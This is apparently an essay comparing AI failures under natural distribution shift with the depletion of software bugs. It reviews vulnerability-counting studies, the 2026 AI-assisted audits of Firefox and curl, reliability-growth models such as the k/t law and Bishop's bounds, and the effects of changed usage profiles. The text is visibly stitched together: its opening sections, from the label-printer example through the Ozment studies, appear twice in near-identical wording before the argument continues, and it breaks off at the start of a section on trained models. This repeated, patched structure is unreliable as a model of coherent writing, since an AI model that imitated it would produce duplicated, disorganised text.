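# AI Failures Under Natural Distribution Shift and the Comparison with Running Out of Software Bugs

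## What it means for software to run out of bugs, and where the attacker comes in

Most AI systems today learn their behaviour from training examples, and they tend to do worse on inputs unlike those examples. Researchers call this difference in inputs distribution shift, and they call it natural when nobody arranged it to make the system fail. For example, a driving system trained on Californian roads might have to drive in snow, or a model that reads X-rays might get images from a new make of scanner. Developers usually handle the resulting failures the way programmers handle bugs, by collecting the cases, correcting the system and releasing a new version.

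Some people expect AI failures under distribution shift to run out for the same reason they expect software bugs to. Each fix leaves one fewer fault, so a system that people use widely and repair diligently should eventually become safe. But that claim is disputed even for software, and most of the evidence on it comes from computer security, where faults do most of their harm because attackers look for them.

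### One small program

A hypothetical program of a few dozen lines prints address labels. It reads a name, copies it into a stretch of memory with room for 64 characters, adds the date and sends the result to a printer. The program has two bugs. It never checks whether the name fits, and its date code leaves out 29 February.

Each mistake is a *fault*, a defect that makes a system fail on certain inputs. A *failure* is the event in which the system does something it should not, or does not do what it should. The leap-day fault is merely annoying, since it causes no failure for four years and then spoils every label for a day. The missing length check causes a failure whenever a name runs past 64 characters, because the extra characters spill into the neighbouring memory. Usually the program crashes, but an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may be able to insert their own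 instructions and take over the machine. That makes the missing check a *vulnerability*, a software fault that an attacker can use to break security.

*Exposure* is the amount of use over which we count failures, here the number of labels. If one name in ten million is too long, the missing check adds one failure per ten million labels to the program's *failure rate*. When the author adds the check, the stock of faults drops from two to one. *Depletion* is this decrease in the stock as people find and fix faults.

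### The depletion argument

Spelled out, the argument that software gets safe this way runs roughly as follows.

1. A given version of a system contains a limited number of faults.
2. Ordinary use, or deliberate search, brings them to light.
3. Each fix removes one fault and adds none.
4. With fewer faults left, failures and new discoveries become rarer.
5. So a system that people keep using, searching and fixing converges on safety.

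Mozilla made a bold version of this claim in *The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 post about the security of its Firefox browser. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it.) Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that finding all of them was now becoming possible.

Step 1 is hard to deny for a fixed piece of code. Step 3 is false as it stands, because any bugfix or new feature may introduce a new problem. This point comes from *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs inside an enormous range of other products. The argument can still hold if fixes remove faults faster than changes add them. A single fix can also remove more than one fault. After receiving several reports of attacks that used the same trick to break out of the browser's protected area,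 Mozilla's engineers changed the design so that the whole family of attacks stopped working.

Step 4 is the one researchers can, at least in principle, check against data, and they have been trying to for more than twenty years.

### Two decades of counting vulnerabilities

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla examined whether discoveries of vulnerabilities slow down as a piece of software ages. He took his data from ICAT, a public vulnerability index run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He first tracked four program versions from their release: Windows NT 4.0 (111 known vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). He fitted straight lines and exponential decay curves to the quarterly counts and found no statistically significant decline for any of the four. He then grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities by the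 year of the release that introduced them. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group had a clear decline in discoveries.

Pooling all 1,391 vulnerabilities did give a falling curve, but pooling favours that result, since a program released in 2000 cannot have five-year-old vulnerabilities in data that stop in 2002. Even so, the decline was slow. Rescorla puts the half-life of a vulnerability at about 2.5 years in one passage and about 3.5 in another, while his fitted exponential, with a time constant of 48.6 months, gives 2.8 years. The decline was slightly slower when he included only severe vulnerabilities. He concluded that there was "only very weak support" for depletion and that he could not rule out that there was none at all.

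*An Inexhaustible Supply of Bugs*, a Princeton CITP blog post on the paper, concluded that patching is a treadmill. Alex Stapleton objected in the comments that bugs can be found at a steady rate even if the supply is finite. Rescorla answered that standard reliability models tie the rate of discovery to the density of faults, so a steady rate suggests that a very large number of bugs remain. Settling the question would require measuring search effort, because if twice as many people look, they can find bugs at the same rate even after half the bugs are gone. Rescorla had no measure of how many people were looking.

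Andy Ozment, then at Cambridge, thought the data were a large part of the trouble. ICAT often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, and its dates could be off by months. For his 2005 paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment used source-code history to date vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers hunt for them as a matter of policy. He found 39 that were present in version 2.2 and were discovered within thirty months of its release. He fitted ten reliability models to the monthly counts, and two passed. Both implied that the supply of vulnerabilities was being depleted, with about 4 of 43 remaining under one model and about 11 of 50 under the other.

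A year later, *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years from version 2.3 and counted 87 vulnerabilities that had been in the code at the start. That is far above even 57, the upper end of the range that one of the earlier models gave for the total, though the two counts are not strictly comparable because they begin from different versions and draw on different databases. Ozment put a note at the head of the 2005 paper sending readers to the newer trend analysis and saying that depletion starts later and goes more slowly than he had first estimated. I take this as a warning about the whole method, since a curve can fit the discoveries to date and be badly wrong about how many vulnerabilities are left.

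## What it means for software to run out of bugs, and where the attacker comes in

Most AI systems today learn from training examples and tend to do worse on inputs unlike those examples. Researchers call this difference between training inputs and later inputs distribution shift, and they call it natural when nobody arranged it to make the system fail. For example, a driving system trained on Californian roads has to drive in snow, or a model that reads X-rays gets images from a new make of scanner. Developers usually handle the resulting failures as programmers handle bugs, by collecting the cases, correcting the system and releasing a new version.

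Some people expect AI failures under natural distribution shift to run out, as they expect software bugs to. They reason that each fix leaves one fewer fault, so a system that people use widely and repair diligently should become safe in time. That claim is disputed even for software. Most of the evidence on it comes from computer security, where faults do most of their harm because attackers look for them.

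### One small program

Suppose a program of a few dozen lines prints address labels. It reads a name, copies it into memory with room for 64 characters, adds the date and sends the result to a printer. Its two bugs are that it never checks whether the name fits and that its calendar has no 29 February.

Each mistake is a *fault*, a defect in a system that causes a failure on certain inputs. A *failure* is an event in which the system does something it should not, or does not do something it should. The leap-day fault causes no failure for four years and then spoils every label for a day, which is merely annoying. The missing length check is more serious. It causes a failure whenever a name is longer than 64 characters, because the extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory. Usually the program just crashes, but someone who chooses the extra characters carefully may be able to insert their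 own instructions and take over the machine. That makes the missing check a *vulnerability*, a software fault that an attacker can use to break security.

*Exposure* is the amount of use over which one counts failures, here the number of labels. If one name in ten million is too long, the missing check adds one failure per ten million labels to the program's *failure rate*. When the author adds the check, the stock of faults drops from two to one. *Depletion* is this shrinking of the stock as people find and fix faults.

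### The depletion argument

Spelled out, the argument that software becomes safe this way runs roughly as follows.

1. A given version of a system contains a limited number of faults.
2. Ordinary use, or deliberate search, brings them to light.
3. Each fix removes one fault and adds none.
4. With fewer faults left, failures and new discoveries become rarer.
5. So a system that people keep using, searching and fixing converges on safety.

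Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 post about Firefox browser security, presents a bold version of this idea. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it. Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that finding all of them was now becoming possible.

Step 1 is hard to deny for a fixed piece of code. Step 3 is false as stated, because code changes can add bugs. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool used inside a huge range of other products, points out in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) that any bugfix or new feature may introduce a new problem. The argument can still hold if fixes remove faults faster than changes add them. A single fix can also remove more than one fault. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes several reports of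 attacks that used the same trick to break out of the browser's protected area. The engineers responded by changing the design so that the trick no longer worked.

Step 4 is the one researchers can check against data, at least in principle, and they have been trying to for more than twenty years.

### Two decades of counting vulnerabilities

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla asked whether vulnerability discoveries slow down as software ages. His data came from ICAT, a public vulnerability index run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He first tracked four program versions from their release: Windows NT 4.0 with 111 known vulnerabilities, Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, Red Hat Linux 7.0 with 51 and FreeBSD 4.0 with 39. He fitted straight lines and exponential decay curves to the quarterly counts and found no statistically significant decline for any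 of the four. He then grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities by the year of the release that introduced them. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries.

Pooling all 1,391 vulnerabilities gave a falling curve, but pooling favours that result because the data stop in 2002, so a program released in 2000 cannot have five-year-old vulnerabilities in them. The decline was still slow. Rescorla puts the half-life of a vulnerability at about 2.5 years in one passage and about 3.5 years in another, while his fitted exponential, with a time constant of 48.6 months, gives a half-life of 2.8 years. When he kept only the severe vulnerabilities, the decline was slightly slower. He concluded that there was "only very weak support" for depletion and that he could not rule out that there was none at all.

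Princeton CITP's *An Inexhaustible Supply of Bugs*, a blog post on the paper, drew the pessimistic conclusion that constant patching brings us no closer to running out of bugs. Alex Stapleton objected in the comments that people can find bugs at a steady rate even if the supply is finite. Rescorla answered that standard reliability models tie the rate of discovery to the density of faults, so a steady rate suggests a very large pool. Settling this would require a measure of search effort, and Rescorla didn't know how many people were looking. If twice as many people look, they can find as many bugs after half have been removed as the smaller group found at the start.

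Andy Ozment, then at Cambridge, thought the data caused much of the trouble. ICAT often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, and its dates could be off by months. So in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), he dated vulnerabilities from the source-code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers hunt for them as a matter of policy. He found 39 that were present in version 2.2 and were discovered within thirty months of its release. He fitted ten reliability models to the monthly counts, and the two that passed his tests both implied depletion. About 4 of 43 vulnerabilities remained under one model, and about 11 of 50 under the other, which allowed for fixes that introduce new faults, at an estimated rate of 0.15 per fix.

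A year later, *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) superseded those totals. It followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years from version 2.3 and counted 87 vulnerabilities that had been in the code at the start. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because they begin from different versions and use different databases, but 87 is far above even 57, the upper end of the range that one of the earlier models gave for the total. Ozment added a note at the top of the 2005 paper referring readers to the newer trend analysis, in which depletion starts later and is slower. It seems that a model can fit the discoveries to date and still badly misestimate how many vulnerabilities remain.

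The longer study is nonetheless the best early evidence that depletion happens. Reports of the old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Only one of seven reliability models fitted the data, and by its estimate people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities by the end. Half of the old vulnerabilities that were found took at least 2.6 years to find. Meanwhile, later versions introduced 53 new ones. Ozment and Schechter could not measure effort either, so reports might have fallen because people lost interest in the old code, not because fewer vulnerabilities remained.

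Some fifteen years later, Shi, Zou and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, using 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. In both projects, the number of vulnerabilities per million lines of code fell with almost every release. In newly written code it varied with no clear trend, so the improvement came from cleaning up old code, not from better programming. However, the count includes only vulnerabilities that someone has found, and there has been less time to find them in recent releases, which makes those releases look safer than they are. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this for the last few releases, but it probably affects earlier ones too, since a tenth of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities lasted more than seven years before being patched.

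### The AI-assisted audits of 2026

The amount of searching for bugs rose suddenly in 2026. Through 2025 Mozilla had shipped 20 to 30 security fixes for Firefox in a typical month. In April 2026 it shipped 423. Of these, 271 came from a first evaluation of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, and Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. One of the faults described was twenty years old, so it was present in every release that Shi and colleagues had counted. The steady number of fixes in 2025 had reflected people's ability to find bugs far more than the number of bugs that existed. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found them all.

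The figures for curl cover a longer period. Stenberg proposed two signs that a project is nearing zero bugs. Newly reported vulnerabilities should be recent additions to the code, because the old ones have already been fixed, and the number of bugfixes should drop. In *more views on curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2025) gives the median age of vulnerabilities reported in 2025 as about six years, compared with about seven in the years before. By April 2026 his graphs showed neither measure starting to fall, and he concluded that curl was "not close" to zero bugs.

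Events so far support his view. The June release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record. In May, according to the security firm AISLE (2026), Stenberg had announced that Mythos had found only one, which could have looked like a sign of nearly clean code. The release after June's fixed 9, although the project had accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) then announced 22 for the 14 October release, and a month later 18 more were waiting. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the maintainers saw no end to the reports and expected no decrease for several months.

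Most of these are minor. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan by Anthropic in November that produced 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low severity. The maintainers confirmed five and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Between 2021 and the October release, they had published only two vulnerabilities that they rated high severity, and the October release added a third. curl may be nearly out of serious bugs while still having many trivial ones, but three cases are too few to tell. Firefox's 180 give no similar indication that its serious bugs are running out.

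None of this refutes Mozilla's claim that the defects are finite, because search effort rose so steeply that reports would have surged even if the number of remaining bugs were falling fast. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that reports will level off within a few years, as they did after an earlier generation of automated testing tools. The surge does limit the depletion argument, because a period with few reports is evidence only that few bugs remain that the search methods used at the time could find.

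### What an attacker changes

One of the Firefox faults Mozilla published occurs only when a web page has a table with more than 65,535 rows and a rarely used layout setting. That many rows overflow a 16-bit counter. Hardly anyone would write such a page by accident, and even fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of generated inputs, missed the fault for years. But an attacker who knows what to include can trigger the fault with a very short page.

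Suppose ordinary use triggers some fault once in a trillion runs. If people run the program a million times a day, they will see that failure about once in 2,700 years, and the fault is nearly harmless. Now an attacker works out the triggering input. The program fails on every run the attacker cares to make, although nobody has touched the code. An input that someone chose because it makes the system fail is an *adversarial input*, and the ordinary failure rate gives almost no guide to how a system will do against such inputs. (Exposure matters too. If each of the 30 billion devices on which AISLE says curl runs used it once a day, a one-in-a-trillion fault would turn up about once a month with no attacker at all.)

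Ordinary bugs often cause visible failures, whereas people rarely trigger vulnerabilities by accident and mostly have to find them by inspecting the code, as Rescorla notes. He cites a study of the Linux kernel in which bugs of all kinds lasted 1.8 years on average, somewhat less than his own estimates for vulnerabilities. The vulnerability record may well understate how fast developers remove the bugs that ordinary users run into.

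Fixing only some faults also helps much more against accidents than against attacks. If 99 out of 100 equally common faults are fixed, accidental failures fall by 99%, but an attacker can still use the remaining fault. In practice, a browser has several layers of defence and attackers generally have to chain a few vulnerabilities together, but the asymmetry remains, and Mozilla gives it as the reason attackers have had the upper hand. It is also why some people find it reassuring when AI faces no attacker, though others dispute how well security thinking applies to AI.

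The difference is one of degree, however, because ordinary software often fails without an attacker. Stenberg counts 14,489 bugfixes and 215 security fixes in curl from the start of the project to its September 2026 release. Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate of 3 to 6 defects per thousand lines of well-written code, but they found only about 0.007 vulnerabilities per thousand lines in OpenBSD. The great majority of faults are useless to an attacker, but people still run into them.

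### Natural distribution shift

The label printer can start failing more often without an attacker or any change to its code. Its author tried it on the customers of one English shop, where one name in ten million was too long. Then a business adopts it in a country where full names are much longer, and one name in a thousand is too long. The equivalent for a trained model is *natural distribution shift*, a difference between training and deployment inputs that nobody arranged in order to cause failure.

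Statisticians treat each example as a pair (x, y) drawn from a probability distribution P(x, y), where x is an input and y is the right answer. Examples in deployment come from a different distribution than those in training. The two distributions can differ in several ways, and a real deployment often combines more than one.

- **Changed inputs.** P(x) changes while the right answer for any given x stays the same, as when a model that learned to recognise animals from daytime photographs gets pictures from a night-vision camera.
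- **Changed proportions of groups.** The same kinds of case occur in a different mix, as when a model that learned to spot skin cancer mostly on pale skin goes to a clinic where most patients have dark skin.
- **Changed relation between input and right answer.** P(y | x) itself changes, as when a model that learned to price flats before a burst of inflation values an identical flat after it.

Whether an input counts as natural or adversarial depends on how it came about, not on what it looks like. Mud on a stop sign could produce almost the same picture as tape that someone stuck there to fool cameras.

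The flat-pricing model is a problem for step 1 of the depletion argument. Its answers may all have been right on the day of its release, in which case there was nothing to find and fix, and it later went wrong without anyone changing it. Conventional programs can fail this way too, as a tax calculator does when the government changes the rate, but then a programmer knows which number to replace.

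## How failure rates fall when faults are fixed during ordinary use

This section assumes that a system's right answers stay the same, that its users keep using it in the same way, and that its developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. The first assumption excludes, for now, failures like those of a tax calculator after the law changes. Depletion should work well under these assumptions, and they are simple enough that we can calculate how fast the failure rate falls. Engineers call this fall *reliability growth*.

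### One fault, then many

The label printer's missing length check causes a failure on a fraction ε of labels, where ε is one in ten million. The chance that one label does not trigger the fault is 1 − ε, so the chance that none of t labels in a row triggers it is (1 − ε)^t, which is very nearly e^(−εt) for small ε. The fault has a 37% chance of still being in the program after ten million labels, and less than a 1% chance after fifty million.

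As long as the fault survives, it causes failures at rate ε. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after t units of use is therefore ε·e^(−εt). For a system with many faults, each with its own ε, the contributions add up:

E(t) = Σ ε·e^(−εt)

When t is 10,000 hours, a fault that causes a failure every 100 hours contributes practically nothing to the sum, because someone has almost certainly run into it by then. A fault that causes a failure every ten million hours is almost certainly still there, but it contributes very little because it so rarely causes a failure. The faults that contribute most are in between. The derivative of ε·e^(−εt) with respect to ε is (1 − εt)·e^(−εt), which is zero when ε = 1/t, and at that point the contribution is 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. No single fault can contribute more than this on average, so N faults together contribute at most N/(e·t).

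Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield published this bound in 1996. Their 2003 paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, lists three assumptions. Removing one fault must not change the failure rates of the others, the pattern of inputs must be stable, and developers must correct any fault as soon as it causes a failure. Under these assumptions, the bound requires no knowledge of the individual faults. A program released with 100 faults will fail on average no more than once per 272 hours after 10,000 hours of use, and no more than once per 2,718 hours after 100,000 hours. Real programs should do better, since a program would fail as often as the bound allows only if every fault had the worst possible failure rate for that moment.

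The bound N/(e·t) is useful only if we know N, the number of faults, or at least an upper limit on it. If the number of faults has no limit, the bound is infinite no matter how large t gets. For ordinary code, engineers can estimate N from the size of the program and the records of similar projects.

A limited number of faults, N, also caps the total number of failures, however many people use the system. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculates this cap when repairs sometimes fail. If each attempt to fix a fault succeeds with probability p, the fault causes 1/p failures on average before it is fixed, and N faults cause at most N/p. His aviation example assumes one dangerous fault and a p of only 0.1, because engineers have to reconstruct in-flight incidents from recordings. He therefore expects ten dangerous failures over the life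 of the fleet, provided the aircraft stay on the ground during each attempted fix. If they keep flying while each fix takes three months, and the manufacturer sells ten units a month, the limit rises to 21. Bishop calls the approach potentially controversial because the average risk over the fleet's life can be low while the earliest passengers face a much higher risk.

### Why large systems improve slowly

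With only one fault, the failure rate E(t) falls exponentially once t passes 1/ε. In large programs it falls far more slowly, roughly as k/t, where k is a constant, so making failures ten times rarer takes ten times as much use. In their technical report *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) explain how a large number of exponential curves can add up to k/t.

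What matters is how widely the faults' rates differ. Suppose a program has as many faults that cause a failure every 100 to 1,000 hours as faults that cause one every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, and the same number again in the next tenfold range, and so on. In mathematical terms, the number of faults with rates between ε and ε + dε is (k/ε)·dε. Putting this into the sum gives

E(t) = ∫ ε·(k/ε)·e^(−εt) dε = k ∫ e^(−εt) dε = k/t

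with the integral running over all positive rates. (In a real program the rates have a top and a bottom, and the result holds approximately while 1/t is well between them.) At any moment, most failures come from faults with rates around 1/t or somewhat below. By the time users have weeded those out, an equally large group of rarer faults has taken their place as the main source of trouble.

Brady and colleagues go further and argue that we should expect k/t from large systems in general. They treat debugging as cooling, with 1/t as the temperature, and show that E·t cannot exceed a constant. They then argue that E·t must stay close to that constant over a wide range of t. This last step is weaker than the "rigorous explanation" they promise. A large program whose faults all had the same rate would satisfy their inequality, yet its failure rate would fall exponentially. The k/t law depends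 on the faults having very different rates, which one has to check against data.

The way programs branch could plausibly spread faults about evenly across tenfold ranges of failure rate. To reach a deeply nested piece of code, a program has to take a particular turn at each of many branches, and each turn has its own probability. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that multiplying many such probabilities gives a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. Near the top of a wide bell curve, the number of faults per tenfold range hardly changes, so E(t) stays close to k/t for a long time. They checked how often pieces of code ran in a European Space Agency antenna program of more than 10,000 lines, and the rates were close to log-normal.

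The log-normal assumption also gives a tighter bound, N/(√(2π)·σ·t), where σ is the width of the bell curve. For seven data sets from IBM and Stratus operating systems, σ was between about 2.6 and 3.5. With σ = 3, a program that starts with 75 faults has a failure rate of at most about 10/t, whereas the general bound is nearly 28/t.

### Adams's data from IBM

The best-known measurements come from Edward Adams, who traced the failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used software products. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his results. The table gives averages over the nine products, whose results differed very little.

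| Years of use per failure, for one fault | Share of all faults | Share of the failures a typical user meets |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

Nobody waited 5,000 years. If 5,000 customers each run a program for a year, together they will meet such a fault about once.

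The two classes of fault that cause failures most often contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures, while the two that cause them least often contain 61.6% of the faults and cause 2.9% of the failures. Ordinary use is therefore a rather good way to find faults, because people tend to run into the most troublesome ones first. Cobb and Mills calculate that testing a program in proportion to its expected use lengthens the time between failures 21 times as much per fix as testing every path through the code. Because a small share of the faults causes most of the failures, most faults remain after fixes have eliminated most failures.

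The figures support the k/ε law of Brady and colleagues only for the rarest faults. Each class in the table has a rate about 3.2 times that of the class above it, so a k/ε distribution would put equal numbers of faults in every class. At the frequent end, each step towards rarer faults instead multiplies their number by about 2.5, and the factor falls to 1.2 between the two rarest classes. Brady and colleagues describe the data as crossing over from ε^(−1.5) to ε^(−1), and count this as good agreement. Among the more common faults, the number rises faster towards the rare end than k/ε predicts, which should make the failure rate fall even more slowly than 1/t. Bishop and Bloomfield cite work by Mullen in which a log-normal curve fits Adams's data better than a power law.

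Adams could only count faults that somebody had run into, so it is unclear whether faults that cause failures less than once in 5,000 years are even more common or start to become rarer. He also found that most of the failures he traced came from earlier attempts to fix something else, which violates the assumption that repairs introduce no new faults. Brady and colleagues think the law still holds, because the analysis comes out much the same if each repair removes, say, 0.85 of a fault on average.

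Tests of a military-style command and control system showed the slower decline. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates the mean time to the next failure at several points during testing and compares it with the total test time so far. If E were exactly k/t, total test time divided by mean time to failure would always equal k. Instead, the ratio rose from 22 at the 40th failure to 70 by the 130th. The general bound does not allow this ratio to exceed N/e, so if the estimates are right, the program must have started with at least 190 faults. Even if all 130 failures had led to a successful fix, at least about 60 faults would have remained.

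Other data are closer to the law. If E = k/t, every fix lowers the failure rate by about the same percentage (just under 10% for k = 10), so the logarithm of the failure rate should fall in a straight line as the number of fixes rises. *Software reliability* reports an experiment that ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs and found a very nearly straight line. The experiment also found that the rates of individual faults varied widely, which ruled out many of the models popular at the time. So k/t is best treated as a rough guide to how large programs improve, and real programs sometimes do worse for long stretches.

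### A steady stream of new failures

Adding up the failure rate over a period gives the number of new faults that users run into. If a product follows the law with k = 10, users run into 10 × ln 10, or about 23, new faults between t and 10t.

| Total hours of use so far | Failure rate | New faults since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 per 100 hours | – |
| 10,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 23 |
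| 100,000 | 1 per 10,000 hours | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 per 100,000 hours | 23 |

Each tenfold increase in use reveals another 23 faults, while the failure rate falls tenfold. The first 23 faults in the table take 9,000 hours of use to appear, and the last 23 take 900,000.

Successful products gain users, however. If total use to date doubles every year, about 7 new faults (10 × ln 2) appear each year, even though the failure rate per hour falls by a factor of about 1,000 over ten years. Someone who looked only at the bug reports could easily conclude that the developers were making no progress. If the amount of use were the same every year instead, the same product would produce about 7 new faults in its second year and only about one in its tenth.

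In principle, users would keep finding 7 new faults a year forever. A real program has a limited number of faults, so the discoveries eventually stop. With k = 10 and fault rates that range over a factor of a million, there are about 138 faults, and finding them all takes roughly twenty years if the product's total use doubles every year.

A steady number of new failures each year is therefore compatible with depletion. Without depletion, the failure rate per hour would stay constant, and the yearly number of failures would double whenever use doubled. Dividing failures by exposure distinguishes the two cases. The vulnerability studies could not do this properly because nobody had recorded how much effort people put into searching. For failures in ordinary use, exposure is often recorded in hours, miles or requests, so the question should be easier to settle.

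The law also implies that very high reliability takes a very long time to reach. The mean time to failure is t/k, so a product with k = 10 needs 100,000 hours of use and repair before it averages 10,000 hours between failures. Littlewood and Strigini mention a common requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even if k were only 1 for faults of that severity, developers would need a billion hours of use to meet the requirement by fixing faults as they appeared, and most of those hours would have to be flown with paying passengers aboard.

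### When the pattern of use changes

Every calculation so far depends on the inputs continuing to arrive in the same proportions, which is doubtful even for conventional software. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the conditions that triggered its faults changed over that time.

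Take the product from the last row of the table, with a million hours behind it and one failure per 100,000 hours. Now 5% of its use moves to new conditions, where it fails once per 1,000 hours. The other 95% goes on as before. The overall failure rate is

0.05 × 1/1,000 + 0.95 × 1/100,000 = 0.0000595 per hour

or about one failure per 17,000 hours. That is a sixfold rise, although nobody has changed the program and 19 hours out of 20 are just as they were. The new 5% of use accounts for 84% of the failures.

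Depletion then starts again in the new conditions. Suppose the product gets a million hours of use in the following year, the new conditions have their own set of faults, and both sets follow the law with k = 10. The law gives a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours after 10,000 hours of use, so the year's 50,000 hours in the new conditions bring that rate down to one per 6,000. The overall rate recovers to about one failure per 76,000 hours, not far from its level before the move. But this requires the new conditions to stay the same for a year. If another share of use moves to unfamiliar conditions every few months, the rate will keep jumping back up.

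Brady and colleagues give a reason to expect that a product could do something like a hundred times worse in new conditions. Repair during use removes the faults that the existing pattern of use tends to trigger and leaves the rest. In their model, debugging removes the fewest faults it can, given the tests that the program has to pass. They call this a version of Murphy's law, because it leaves as many faults as possible for a later change of use to trigger. After a million hours, nearly all the surviving faults are ones that the old use triggered less than once in several hundred thousand hours. A change of use can't lower their rates much in absolute terms, but it can raise them enormously. In their own experience as software developers, a team of testers soon reaches diminishing returns, and a different tester who is then given the program often finds important bugs quite quickly.

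Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, studied a program that calculates a nuclear reactor's power from instrument readings and decides whether to shut the reactor down. He ran the program 10,000 times on each of three kinds of random input: readings clustered around the middle of their range, readings spread evenly across it, and readings clustered at the extremes. He then used how often each piece of code ran to calculate how much the bound on the failure rate would change if developers tested with one kind of input and users supplied another.

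After testing on mid-range readings, switching to evenly spread ones raised the bound by a factor of 115, and switching to extreme ones raised it by a factor of 346. Much of the code handles readings near the limits, and 6 of the 140 reachable pieces of code never ran on mid-range readings. After testing on evenly spread readings, switching to extreme ones raised the bound by only 21%, and switching to mid-range ones lowered it by 10%.

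The calculation behind these factors assumes that each fault sits in one piece of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that code runs. Bishop also measured how often each of 12 known faults in the program caused a failure under the different inputs. Using those measured rates, he again found a very large rise in failures when the inputs switched from mid-range to evenly spread readings, and a fall when they switched the other way. The rise was much larger than the sixfold one in the example above.

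A smaller effect appears in programs written by AI coding agents. The blog Shape of Code reports failure rates up to 3.9 times as high when only the distribution of the inputs changed. The programs took sets of points as input, and they failed more often when the points were closer together. Different coding mistakes could have made the failure rate fall instead, as it did for one Python version.

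Bishop's field data may include a natural case of distribution shift. The reliability of a commercial switching device improved at first, then dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use. He suggests that the device moved from field trials to full operation at that point. If so, even field trials were a poor guide to how customers would use the device.

Bishop recommends testing rarely used code more than its share of expected use would justify. Cobb and Mills instead recommend testing in proportion to expected use, because this lowers the failure rate fastest. Their approach is best as long as use stays the same, but it leaves a program exposed to failures if use changes. Bishop still doesn't want to give up realistic tests, since testers can seldom cover all parts of a real program evenly.

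### How the inputs get chosen

The same missing length check in the label printer did very different amounts of harm at the English shop, in the country with longer names, and when an attacker exploited it, because the inputs that trigger it were chosen in different ways.

When ordinary use doesn't change, users supply inputs in the same proportions as earlier users did. Past repairs then protect future users about as well as they can, because the faults most likely to cause the next failure are also the ones developers were most likely to have found already.

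Under natural shift, the mix of inputs changes for reasons unrelated to where the faults are, such as a new market or a change in the weather. A shift may happen to avoid the faults, as Bishop's switch to mid-range readings did, but one should usually expect harm, because earlier repairs have left mainly the faults that the old inputs seldom reached. The amount of harm depends on how different the new inputs are, and engineers have found it hard to predict. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Bishop's 2002 method can convert a reliability bound from one environment to another, but only if one can measure how often each piece of code runs in both.

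Even a worst-case calculation may not hold against an attacker, who picks inputs because they cause failures. Bishop calculated that after the reactor program was tested on mid-range readings, no change of inputs should raise the bound by a factor of more than about 1,059. But he assumed that the share of inputs that cause a failure within each piece of code stays the same, and an attacker would raise that share by choosing those inputs.

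If the change lasts, users run into the faults that matter under the new conditions, developers fix them, and the failure rate eventually falls back below N/(e·t). Repairs work differently against an attacker, who looks for another fault when one is fixed.

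## Why trained models fail on ordinary inputs that differ from their training data

The two bugs in the label printer were mistakes in code that somebody wrote. A trained model's behavior comes instead from millions or billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the model's answers match the examples. The model can learn any pattern that improves the match, even one that has nothing to do with the task.

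*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already thought were cancerous, so it predicted cancer well in the training images. It is no help in a clinic that uses the model before a doctor has assessed the lesion.

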